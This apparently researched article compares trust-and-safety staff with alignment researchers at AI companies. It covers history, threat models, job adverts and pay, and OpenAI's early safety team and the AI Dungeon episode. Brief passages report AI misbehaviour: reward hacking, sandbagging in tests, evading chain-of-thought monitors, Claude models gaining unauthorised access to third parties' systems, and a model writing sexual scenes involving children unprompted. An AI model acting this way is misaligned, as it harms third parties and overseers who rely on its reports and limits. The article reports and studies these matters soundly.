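# Cultural and professional divides between trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers in AI companies

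## Trust-and-safety work and alignment research in AI companies

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ two groups of staff who both describe their work as safety. Trust-and-safety staff write and enforce the company's rules against harmful use of its products. Alignment researchers do technical work on making AI systems try to do what their designers or users intend. Trust-and-safety work came to AI companies from social media and online marketplaces. Alignment research grew out of worry about AI itself, and many alignment researchers are concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Both groups may work on the same model, and occasionally on the same conversation with it, but they tend to look for different dangers.

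### How trust and safety grew up

*The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), begins before the early 2000s, when almost no technology company had a team for moderating what its users did. The owner of a forum deleted abusive comments or blocked spammers, usually without published rules or any way to appeal. The term "trust and safety" came with online commerce. TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* dates it to 1999 to 2010 and credits the auction site eBay as an early adopter. Buyers on eBay sent money to strangers, so the company needed them to trust that their purchases would arrive.

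Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, gives a less flattering account of eBay. Drawing on internal and public documents from 1995 to 2007, he argues that the company began with an ideal of users policing one another, then dropped it under corporate pressure as it became a public multinational. In his reading, the language of user protection gave central control a moral justification, and other platforms later adopted both the language and the control.

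Social media made the work much larger. The law professor Danielle Citron told Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, that Del Harvey was one of two people handling spam and abuse at Twitter in early 2009. Citron says platforms began spending serious money and publishing rules around 2014, when harassment of women in gaming and the posting of celebrities' private photographs alarmed advertisers. By the mid-2010s the largest platforms had hundreds of trust-and-safety employees and thousands of contractors, according to Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. The employees came from fields including law, social science, engineering and law enforcement. Technology companies have since dismissed many of these employees, and Citron and Waldman think the remaining work is turning into legal compliance.

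### What trust-and-safety staff do in an AI company

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team writes the usage policy, which sets out how people may use its model, Claude. In trust and safety, writing such rules is called content policy. Outside specialists in terrorism, child safety and mental health then test the rules with difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, for example, one outside partner looked for cases where Claude might give voters outdated information, and Anthropic added a banner directing them to an authoritative source.

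Enforcement starts with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden. Engineers can build one by training a model on labelled examples or by giving a general-purpose model written instructions. Either way, someone has to decide how suspicious a message must look before the company acts on it. A stricter setting catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside a conversation, each for one kind of harm. When one flags a message, the system can steer Claude's reply with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

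Staff also look at accounts over time. They issue warnings, close accounts in severe cases, and search for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as a group of accounts running an influence campaign. They handle emergencies too. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* places crisis and incident response in operations teams, along with moderation. According to a job advertisement that a recruitment site reposted, OpenAI housed Trust & Safety Operations inside its customer support organisation and wanted people who could investigate complex cases.

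Some trust-and-safety work happens before any misuse. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that spammers would find it useful, so before the launch it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

### Where alignment research came from

Alignment research has no comparable history of customer complaints. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Both argued that an AI system far more intelligent than people could cause disaster if its goals differed from human goals. The field calls it misalignment when a system pursues something its designers did not intend, which can happen without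 anyone being malicious.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers in industry and universities, turned the concern into an engineering agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task. Another was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work they lack the time or ability to check in full.

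*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community around these ideas recruited through its own network of web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. It traces the network's roots to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In its hypothetical example of a typical path, a computer science student reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a student society, decides to work on risks from AI, and joins a company that builds language models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built this intellectual world largely outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths in doing so.

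Trust and safety recruited more haphazardly. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 trust-and-safety professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* and found that most early entrants came to the field by accident.

Inside a company, alignment researchers run experiments on models. A researcher might give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking an instruction, record how often it does this, change the training, and run the test again. Anthropic groups its alignment work into two categories, one for training and one for evaluation and oversight, and much of the output is published articles. Some of it concerns past events rather than the future, including a recent article on four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems.

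Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method from alignment research that most people have encountered, usually without knowing it. People compare answers from a model and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Paul Christiano, one of the method's principal architects, led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. A known weakness of RLHF is that it rewards answers people approve of, which are sometimes wrong.

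RLHF is also a place where the two occupations meet, because the people who rate answers need rules about what a good answer to a question on, say, self-harm looks like. Anthropic's Safeguards staff discuss such behaviour with the teams that train Claude, and can work with them on changes to the reward models. (Whether training a chatbot to be inoffensive deserves the name of alignment at all is a quarrel of its own.)

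### Two threat models

A threat model specifies who or what could cause harm, to whom, how, and how badly. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes trust and safety as a continuing contest between attackers, such as scammers and harassers, and defenders, such as moderators and child safety hotlines. The central case in alignment research has no attacker. The entries below are generalisations, and many people on either side would object to some of them.

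| | Trust and safety | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A person who uses the product to hurt or cheat someone | The AI system itself, when it pursues something nobody intended |
| Victims | Particular people, often identifiable; sometimes the user | Users and outside organisations in small cases; all of humanity in the worst |
| Frequency | Every day, in large numbers | Small failures turn up in tests and in use; the worst case has never occurred |
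| Available evidence | User reports, account records, flagged conversations | Experiments, evaluations, a few real incidents, theoretical argument |
| Time horizon | Minutes to months | The next model, and the decades after it |
| Measure of success | Less abuse, quicker responses, few wrongful bans | Grounds for confidence in a model's behaviour where people cannot check it; no agreed measure |

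The difference in evidence probably explains much of the rest of the table. A trust-and-safety team can count this month's fraud cases and compare them with last month's. An alignment researcher who fears human extinction cannot wait for a first case, so they have to argue from smaller failures in experiments to larger ones that might follow. That can look like speculation to somebody trained on case files. The researcher may see the case files as evidence about the wrong problem, because records of what scammers did with last year's model are of little use for predicting what a much more capable model would do unprompted.

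### One request, two sets of questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily between people. A trust-and-safety investigator begins with the person. In *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, a lecture from a Stanford course, Stamos teaches students to ask who the users are, what they intend, what networks they belong to and what they do. Because a virology student and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence, the investigator would check how old the account is, what else its owner has asked, and whether other accounts sent similar requests in the same week. The investigator then decides whether to block the answer, warn the user, close the account, or perhaps alert someone outside the company. A rule broad enough to stop every such request will also stop people who work on vaccines. A model's refusal of harmless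 requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal.

An alignment researcher is likely to care less about this particular user and more about the model. If the model refused, the researcher would ask whether the refusal came from its training or from a filter. They would also ask whether it would still refuse if the user split the question into ten innocent-looking parts, or if the request came up halfway through a long task that the model was carrying out on its own. If the model answered, they would ask whether it failed to recognise the danger or had learned in training that helpful answers win approval. If it showed little knowledge of pathogens in a test, they would ask whether it lacked the knowledge or was performing below its ability. The researcher might also ask about cases with no user involved, such as whether a model might do something dangerous in biology because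 it served a goal of the model's own.

Trust-and-safety work can also concern catastrophic harm. A biological attack by a person using an AI system would be misuse, the ordinary subject of trust and safety, and it could be catastrophic. Anthropic's Safeguards team tests with government bodies and private firms whether a model would give such a person "uplift", meaning capabilities they would not have had without it. OpenAI's advertisement for trust-and-safety staff also mentions catastrophic risks. The two groups therefore differ mostly in whether they focus on harm caused by people using the system or by the system itself, rather than in how severe the harm could be.

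### People who fit neither group

Several jobs fall between trust-and-safety work and alignment research. Model policy writers, for example, draft rules for how a model should respond, and the company uses those rules to train and test the model. The work resembles content policy, except that the rules govern the model's behavior instead of the user's.

Red-teamers attack a model to find its failures before outsiders do. Anthropic lists its Frontier Red Team separately from alignment, but moderators also do red-teaming. *AURA* (2024), a study of "content work", included interviews with 22 people, of whom 16 reported doing content moderation, 16 data labelling and 7 red-teaming. Only 8 identified with a single activity.

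Applied safety researchers build the safeguards around a deployed model, such as filters and monitoring. They need machine learning skills and may publish papers, but the tools they build are for enforcement. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, uses a method that summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together to detect abuse by an account. The company published the method on its alignment researchers' blog.

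AI ethics researchers are a third group, and the public argument between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" involves them more than it does trust-and-safety staff. They study bias, injustice and other present harms of AI. Many object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already hurts, while their critics reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Trust-and-safety staff share the interest in present harm, but they work inside the company and enforce its rules, which ethics researchers often criticise from outside.

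### What the evidence can bear

No published survey appears to compare trust-and-safety staff with alignment researchers inside one AI company. The available evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own weakness.

Job advertisements are good evidence of the duties a company wants done, the background it asks for and the pay it offers, but they don't establish who got the job or how colleagues treated them. Reposted copies, like the one of OpenAI's advertisement, may also be out of date. Company posts can also be partly recruitment material. Anthropic's account of its Safeguards team is detailed and first-hand, but it closes with an invitation to apply for work there.

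Interviews reveal more about culture, but their samples are small and seldom random. Shulruff and Menking recruited their 47 interviewees through events and personal referrals between June 2023 and July 2024. Almost three quarters had at least ten years in the field and all but two still worked in technology, so people who had left in disgust are probably missing. The study also covers platforms in general, not AI companies in particular. Its main finding on motive is that staff want above all to protect users, which conflicts with Denyer Willis's earlier conclusion, based on 64 interviews, that they chiefly protect their employers. Confidentiality also limits the evidence. Shulruff and Menking did not ask anyone to breach an agreement with an employer, and *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams*, from the children's online safety campaign group 5Rights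 Foundation, alleges that companies keep such staff quiet.

On the alignment side, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked researchers a standard list of questions about their views on human-level AI and its risks, not about their workplaces, so their answers cannot be compared with those of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees.

Direct testimony about the gap between the two groups comes largely from the trust-and-safety side. In *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, Callegari reported from a 2024 trust-and-safety conference that the two communities had "developed somewhat independently". At a session there, Dave Willner, who had earlier led trust and safety at OpenAI, spoke of remaining gaps in safety practice. Callegari's own example was that AI teams working on datasets might not know the established procedures for handling illegal content. Vykhrest, who worked in trust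 and safety at TikTok and Rockstar Games, likewise describes conversations that run in parallel in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), though she grants that alignment raises technical problems her field has not faced. These views are informed, but they come from people who want AI companies to make more use of their profession.

Organisation charts, which outsiders can sometimes reconstruct from announcements and press reports, show who reports to whom but are a poor guide to influence. In the conversation with Jackson, the law professor Ari Waldman pointed out that a company can set up any team it likes but give it no route to power, or split the team's budget among several departments so that the team's head has to beg each of them for money.

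Publication data look more solid, but they compare AI safety with AI ethics rather than with trust-and-safety work. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They sorted papers by keywords and a language model, and left out preprints, a form in which AI companies release much of their research. The labels also separate authors less cleanly than the 83.1% figure suggests, since 51% of those with at least two papers counted as mixed. Trust-and-safety staff mostly write policies, case notes and enforcement guidelines, which seldom appear at machine learning conferences, so a study of co-authors would miss them even if they worked with alignment researchers every day.

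## What job advertisements show about background, pay and promotion

Anthropic and OpenAI usually state a salary range in their job advertisements, so readers can compare what each company offers trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers. In 2026 both companies were hiring for both kinds of work.

### The jobs

Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) advertises a job managing the daily review of suspected child sexual abuse material, deciding ambiguous cases and coordinating reports to bodies such as NCMEC, the American centre that receives reports of child exploitation. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) advertises a job looking for influence campaigns, election interference and people who use Claude to track or profile others.

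Other Safeguards staff write the rules that these analysts enforce. Anthropic wants its *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) to be a weapons expert who can decide where civilian engineering ends and weapons development begins, which is hard because the same components often serve both. Its *Policy Design Manager, Age-Appropriate Design* covers protections for minors and limits on adult sexual content. Despite the word "manager" in both titles, the listed duties do not include managing staff.

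OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* investigates suspected abuse and prepares the reports to NCMEC. Its *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* works on the front line, taking the most urgent cases of every kind at any hour. Its *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* is an experienced employee who takes on a new or poorly understood risk, works out how to handle it, and builds a routine that other people can run.

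On the alignment side, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* combines the engineer and scientist roles, which some employers separate. One sample project is to train a model to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and measure how well it succeeds. OpenAI advertises a general post, *Researcher, Alignment*, and more specialised ones. The *Researcher, Alignment Science* post involves training models to follow a user's intent and to report their own mistakes honestly. The *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* post involves studying whether a monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

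| Post | Annual pay | Experience and education | On-call or weekend duty | Disturbing material | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust and safety** | | | | | |
| Anthropic, child safety enforcement | $245,000–285,000 | Trust-and-safety work on child protection; bachelor's degree or equivalent | None stated | Regular | None stated |
| Anthropic, integrity enforcement | $285,000–330,000 | Trust and safety, enforcement or threat intelligence; bachelor's degree or equivalent | Possible at weekends and on holidays | Possible | None stated |
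| Anthropic, weapons policy | $245,000–285,000 | Applied weapons expertise; bachelor's degree or equivalent | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, age-appropriate design policy | $245,000–285,000 | Child safety, developmental science or similar; advanced degree preferred | None stated | Possible | None stated |
| OpenAI, child safety enforcement | $158,400–220,000 | Abuse investigations or similar; no degree named | Rotation with one weekend day in the working week | Regular | None stated |
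| OpenAI, global safety response | $189,000–210,000 | At least 5 years; no degree named | Nights, weekends and holidays | Possible | None stated |
| OpenAI, senior operations | $252,000–335,000 | At least 8 years; no degree named | None stated | Possible | None stated |
| **Alignment** | | | | | |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–500,000 | Engineering and some AI research; bachelor's degree or equivalent | None stated | None stated | Papers, blog posts and talks |
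| OpenAI, general alignment | $295,000–500,000 | PhD or equivalent research experience | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, alignment science | $250,000–445,000 | Hands-on work with large models; no degree named | None stated | None stated | Expected when results advance the field |
| OpenAI, chain-of-thought monitoring | $250,000–445,000 | Hands-on work with large models; no degree named | None stated | None stated | Expected when results advance the field |

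Formal education requirements differ less between the two groups than one might expect. Anthropic tells alignment applicants that they need no formal credentials, but it prefers an advanced degree in developmental psychology or a related field for the age-appropriate design post. OpenAI asks for a doctorate or equivalent experience in only one of its three alignment posts.

The companies ask trust-and-safety applicants for years of experience and knowledge of a particular harm, and alignment applicants for evidence that they can build things and run experiments. Anthropic conducts all its interviews for the alignment post in the programming language Python, and OpenAI counts mathematics contests and competitive programming as signs of ability. An experienced investigator of child abuse would have little to offer in a Python interview. OpenAI says its investigator job does not require engineering,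 so winning programming prizes would give an applicant no obvious claim to it.

Neither company requires applicants to have worked in the branch of safety they would join. OpenAI told applicants for a research post on the safety of AI agents that they needed no experience in safety or alignment. Anthropic treats trust-and-safety experience as an advantage, not a requirement, for its weapons specialist. The two groups may therefore differ partly because the companies recruit them from different labour markets, apart from any difference in their convictions.

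Working conditions differ more clearly. Besides the posts in the table, OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* includes rotating on-call duty, and Anthropic's *Policy and Enforcement lead, Safeguards Emerging Products* must be on call about once a quarter and may see sexual or violent material. None of the four alignment advertisements mentions either burden. Some alignment researchers surely read unpleasant model output or get up at night to fix a training run, but the companies evidently see no need to warn applicants.

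A job advertisement that requires alignment researchers to publish does not necessarily give them the freedom to publish what they choose. OpenAI wants public research "when results advance the broader science of alignment", which leaves room for the company to decide that a result does not. Trust-and-safety staff can also have an audience outside the company, as OpenAI expects its abuse investigators to present findings to the press, governments and law enforcement agencies.

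### How large the pay gap is

The midpoint of Anthropic's alignment salary range is $425,000, about 1.6 times the $265,000 midpoint of its child safety enforcement range. The OpenAI ratios below also compare midpoints, but they are ranges because OpenAI's alignment posts have two different midpoints.

| Trust-and-safety post | Midpoint | Alignment midpoint at the same company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
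| Anthropic, child safety enforcement and both policy posts | $265,000 | $425,000 | 1.60 |
| Anthropic, integrity enforcement | $307,500 | $425,000 | 1.38 |
| OpenAI, child safety enforcement | $189,200 | $347,500–397,500 | 1.84–2.10 |
| OpenAI, global safety response | $199,500 | $347,500–397,500 | 1.74–1.99 |
| OpenAI, senior operations | $293,500 | $347,500–397,500 | 1.18–1.35 |

At Anthropic the pay ranges do not overlap. The lowest salary it offers an alignment researcher is $350,000, and the highest it offers for any of the four trust-and-safety posts is $330,000. A difference in date does not explain this, because a job board listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) at the same $350,000 to $500,000 on 30 June 2026, ten days before Anthropic published the two enforcement posts. At OpenAI the ranges overlap somewhat at the senior level. Pay for the senior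 operations analyst starts at $252,000, slightly above the minimum for two of the three alignment posts.

These ratios leave out equity, which could matter more than salary. OpenAI offers equity with every post in the table but does not state the amount. If researchers receive larger grants, the gap in total pay is wider than the ratios show.

Seniority also complicates pay comparisons. The top of OpenAI's advertised pay range for an alignment science researcher is 78% above the bottom, compared with 11% for a global safety response analyst. The alignment advertisement probably covers several levels of seniority and the response advertisement only one, so comparing midpoints may mean comparing a fairly senior researcher with a mid-level analyst.

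The ratios are also a poor measure of how much a company values either kind of safety, because they include the market price of machine-learning skill. The job board Fast AI Jobs, which carried the copy of Anthropic's alignment post, calculated a median of $300,000 from 89 research-engineer salaries on its site. That is higher than the midpoints of six of the seven trust-and-safety ranges above. An employer hiring a good research engineer for alignment has to compete with employers that want the same person for work unrelated to safety.

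Advertised pay can also change. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* (2025) offered a flat $284,000. At that salary, the ratio for this post would be between 1.22 and 1.40 instead of between 1.84 and 2.10. The later version of the advertisement covers more locations and may be for a less senior employee, but OpenAI gives no reason for the change.

Anthropic's figures have moved in the other direction. In spring 2025 it offered $170,000 to $200,000 for a *Safeguards Policy Analyst* and $280,000 to $625,000 for alignment researchers. The midpoint for researchers was about 2.4 times the analyst's, compared with 1.6 times the policy specialists' in 2026. In 2024 the company's *Trust and Safety Responsible Deployment Policy Lead* post required at least eight years' experience and three years of managing a team, and offered $240,000 to $285,000. By 2026 a policy specialist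 with no team could earn almost exactly the same. Anthropic may have started to pay more for policy work, or it may have begun to hire more senior people under new titles. Either way, one year's advertisements don't establish a lasting pay ratio between the two occupations.

### Two career ladders

In order of seniority, the trust-and-safety posts run from front-line review through investigation and policy to management. This career path is a reconstruction, since the companies do not promise promotion from one level to the next, and a weapons engineer can be hired directly into a mid-level post.

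Most of the lowest-ranking trust-and-safety workers are outside the company. Anthropic's child safety analyst trains "review partners" who examine the material, and checks their work. Anthropic does not say who employs them, but the phrase and the analyst's duty of "ongoing relationship management" suggest contractors. OpenAI lists external vendors among the people its senior analyst will work with and considers experience with vendor operations a bonus. The advertisements do not give these workers' pay, so the ratios above leave out what is probably the worst-paid part of trust and safety.

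Dave Willner, who worked at Airbnb before OpenAI, describes moderation as entry-level work and puts average retention in Airbnb's outsourced teams at about nine months. At that rate, a team of 100 would have to recruit about 133 people a year to stay the same size. Few of them would stay long enough to become experts, and most would leave with far less than the five years' experience that OpenAI requires for its own front-line job. Willner's figure is one manager's account of one company outside the AI industry, but if turnover among AI companies' contractors is even roughly similar, contract moderation is a poor route to more senior jobs.

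An employee who joins a company can move towards policy and then management. The lead for emerging products manages a team of policy and enforcement analysts. Anthropic's *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* is near the top, manages other managers and is responsible for areas including child safety, user well-being and election integrity. The post pays $330,000 to $395,000. Even this post has a lower midpoint than the alignment post, which involves no management, and its upper limit is $105,000 lower.

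The head of policy design also needs a working understanding of how companies train and release their most advanced models. Anthropic does not require this of its enforcement analysts, though it wants some of them to have experience with generative AI products. An analyst who hopes to be promoted to that job would have to learn this first, perhaps by working on the classifiers that flag misuse. Someone who has only reviewed cases, however well, may lose the job to a person who already knows how training works.

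Many people start on the path to alignment research at university, after which some take a doctorate and others go into research engineering. Another way in is through fellowships and mentoring schemes such as MATS, in which established researchers supervise newcomers on a research project. A newcomer with neither a doctorate nor a job at an AI company can leave with a piece of research and a supervisor who can vouch for it.

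Papers matter at every stage of a researcher's career. Anthropic lists authorship of research papers among the things a strong candidate may have, and the job includes contributing to more of them. Researchers can show their papers to another employer, but investigators cannot take confidential case files to an interview. Researchers therefore have an advantage when changing jobs, even if they are no better at their work.

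The wide salary ranges probably help researchers too. If one advertisement covers several levels of seniority, a researcher can earn much more over time while continuing to do research. In trust and safety, a comparable rise seems to require moving to a different post, often in management.

Some people move between the career ladders. Andrea Vallone, for example, went from leading policy work to alignment research. But an enforcement analyst applying through the ordinary process would need the programming and experimental experience that alignment jobs require.

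### Why alignment research may have higher standing

Alice Hunsberger, a long-standing trust-and-safety practitioner, says that companies see the work as a cost centre, a department that spends money without bringing any in. OpenAI places trust-and-safety operations under customer support, as its advertisement for a *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* also shows. This fits her complaint, because managers often try to run support cheaply.

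Distance from revenue cannot fully explain the difference in standing, though, because alignment research does not directly sell anything either. Some trust-and-safety staff are much closer to revenue. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* belongs to a new team meant to let the company expand its advertising safely. If closeness to revenue decided standing, this team should rank above people who study chains of thought.

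More plausibly, executives regard research as an investment and enforcement as upkeep. Alignment methods can improve the product as well as make it safer, and OpenAI expects its alignment scientists to build successful techniques into the models it releases. A fraud investigation protects revenue the company already has. That may be worth just as much, but it is harder to credit to anyone because success means preventing a loss.

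A related argument concerns visibility. Researchers publish papers under their own names, and outsiders can admire them, while most trust-and-safety work stays inside the company. Visibility very likely affects reputation, but its effect on pay is hard to isolate because most of the people who publish also have highly paid technical skills.

Another possibility is that AI companies, or the people who run them, believe that harm from future AI systems matters more than the harms trust and safety deals with. Anthropic tells alignment applicants that the work focuses on risks from powerful future systems. But pay is a poor guide to what a company thinks is important. Anthropic calls child safety one of its highest-priority harm areas, yet it offers its child safety analyst $40,000 to $45,000 less than an integrity analyst advertised on the same day in the same department. The child safety analyst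 also looks at more distressing material. The integrity post may be more senior, but Anthropic does not appear to pay extra for work because it is important or distressing.

People worried about catastrophe do not always look down on enforcement. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs list from the movement where much of the alignment community began, includes an Anthropic enforcement job on violence and extremism. The board lists it under AI safety and policy and describes it as having a direct impact on an important cause. This one listing does not show how alignment researchers treat enforcement colleagues at work.

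Scarce technical skill explains the pay gap best. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* is a trust-and-safety post for someone who trains models to detect harmful behaviour, so the department also employs people with the more highly paid skills. For one technical post, Anthropic listed experience of building trust-and-safety detection systems as an advantage and offered $320,000 to $425,000. The alignment midpoint is only about 14% above the midpoint of that range. Most of the gap therefore disappears when alignment pay is compared with a technical employee's pay instead of an analyst's.

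Pay seems to rise when many rich companies want the same skill at the same time, as they do with machine learning. Scarcity alone is not enough to raise it. People with deep, applied knowledge of weapons systems who can also write clear policy must be rare, yet Anthropic offers them the same pay range as its specialist in age-appropriate design.

A stricter test of whether machine-learning skill explains the pay gap would look at alignment staff who do not do machine learning. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, for example, writes project plans and coordinates work on the alignment team's priorities. If the job pays about as much as a senior operations job in trust and safety, the gap is mostly due to skill. A much higher salary would suggest that people are paid more simply for being on the alignment team.

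## OpenAI's first trust-and-safety team, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI was still mainly a research company in 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company had released an earlier text generator as open-source software that anyone could copy and run, but GPT-3 was a service, so OpenAI could see what customers did with it and refuse to serve them. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI promised to vet customers and made most of them use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

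Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to run product safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a podcast interview, he recalls a company of about 180 people with no content policy. The terms of service prohibited obvious abuses such as illegal surveillance, but OpenAI had no settled position on erotica or on violent writing about ethnic groups. Its content filter was very inaccurate. One of Adler's first projects was to adjust the filter's confidence threshold for flagging text, which made it stricter where it mattered and less of a nuisance to customers. He later worked on a replacement, and then on the moderation API, which developers can use to check text against OpenAI's rules.

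Adler arrived just as several of the company's most safety-minded researchers were leaving. Within about a week, his manager, Mira Murati, told him that a group was leaving to found Anthropic, including two of the GPT-3 paper's three main authors. Others followed over the next two or three months. Adler thinks that if they had stayed, he would have spent much of his job mediating between them and the colleagues they disagreed with. As he understood it second-hand, they thought OpenAI had started selling AI too early, though they did not object to selling it as such. One of their reasons was that OpenAI lacked the technical means to govern how customers used its models. If he is right, the researchers were complaining in part that OpenAI had too little of what a trust-and-safety team provides.

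### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon was a text adventure game from Latitude, a Utah startup. The player typed an action and a language model wrote what happened next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 with OpenAI's free model and added GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI cited the game in marketing materials as an example of what the technology could do, and exempted Latitude from the filters that most customers had to use.

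In April 2021, Wired reported, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude switched on a new moderation system, and players protested. Some complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Others were angry that staff might read their private stories, including sexual fiction about adults, which Latitude still allowed.

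Latitude blames the haste with which it had to build its own content filter. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says the company agreed when OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit the sexual exploitation of children. But Latitude then had to choose between building a filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that Latitude had never meant to police what players wrote and preferred to help them avoid content they did not want to see. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, which is hard to reconcile with the choice Latitude describes, unless OpenAI hardened its position later.

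Adler wrote in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that players began some of the sexual scenes and the model began others. Players had noticed early on that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. The episode therefore involved both misuse and, on a small scale, a model doing something nobody intended. A company can ban players who ask for such scenes, but a ban does not fix a model that writes them unasked.

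Adler's essay also mentions an analysis in which more than 30% of players' conversations were explicit. This is probably the analysis Wired described, by a player who had found a security flaw and downloaded stories from four days in April. He reported that 31% of a sample of 188,000 stories contained words suggesting sexual content. This figure does not show how many of the stories involved children.

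After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited all erotic uses of its models. The ban covered much more than the abuse that had prompted the debate. Adler says the staff were worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, rather than about erotica itself, and had no tools for managing erotic use safely.

### Dave Willner's route to OpenAI

Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, came from social media. In 2008 he was helping Facebook users reset their passwords, according to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from Stanford Cyber Policy Center. He joined Facebook's original team of moderators, wrote the company's first systematic content policies and built the team that maintained them. He left in 2013, consulted for startups, and went to Airbnb in 2015 to build its community policy team. He left Airbnb in 2021 and began working with OpenAI, first as a consultant.

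Willner held the post for a year and a half, including during the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and moved to an advisory role in 2023. The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down* quotes his explanation that he could not keep up an intense job while raising young children.

### The factions around him

The journalist Karen Hao describes a "Safety clan" at OpenAI in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. Many of the clan's members were early adherents of effective altruism. Hao describes that movement as centred on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people counts as 8,000 expected deaths, and more if one includes the future generations who would never live. Someone who reasons this way can rank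 an unlikely catastrophe above a harm that happens every day.

Hao reports that funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, and that the growing community supplied the Safety clan with new members after the Anthropic departures. The new members used "timeline" to mean how soon a person expected AI to reach major milestones, and "p(doom)" to mean the probability that person put on catastrophe. People who wanted to build faster became known as Boomers, and those who feared disaster as Doomers. Hao is critical of both groups and compares them to religious believers, so her descriptions of their motives warrant some caution.

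She gave a shorter account in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*. One faction had joined OpenAI to build products. The other trusted its nonprofit structure to restrain the business and included people who feared existential risk. ChatGPT drove them apart. The first faction saw its 100 million users as proof of commercial potential, while the second saw people using a powerful tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and concluded that development should slow down.

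Hao does not assign the trust-and-safety staff to either faction, and they fit neither very well. People in the Safety clan saw abuse of ChatGPT as evidence about where AI was heading, while the new staff had to find and stop it, whatever it implied about the future.

Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that during preparations for GPT-4 there was a large split between people who asked whether the model itself could do harm and people who feared that releasing it would set off a race between companies. OpenAI took the second worry seriously enough to commission forecasts of how the public would react to a loud or quiet launch. More safety testing could not settle that worry, and neither could Willner's team by stopping every abusive user, because a harmless GPT-4 might start a race just as easily. Adler does not say which teams were on which side, and many researchers must have cared about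 immediate harm too.

Adler's career shows that a person's job can be a poor guide to their convictions. He joined OpenAI because he believed in its long-term mission, but found that the important work for someone with his skills was on immediate problems. After GPT-4, he moved to the governance team to work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, OpenAI was becoming more of a product company. New employees had once learned that it was not just a research lab but also had a product arm. About halfway through Adler's time there, a speaker opened a safety off-site by saying that OpenAI was not just a product company but also a research lab. Adler asked who in the room had worked there before it was a commercial business, and remembers that about four of the 60 or 70 people had.

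### Willner's argument about classification

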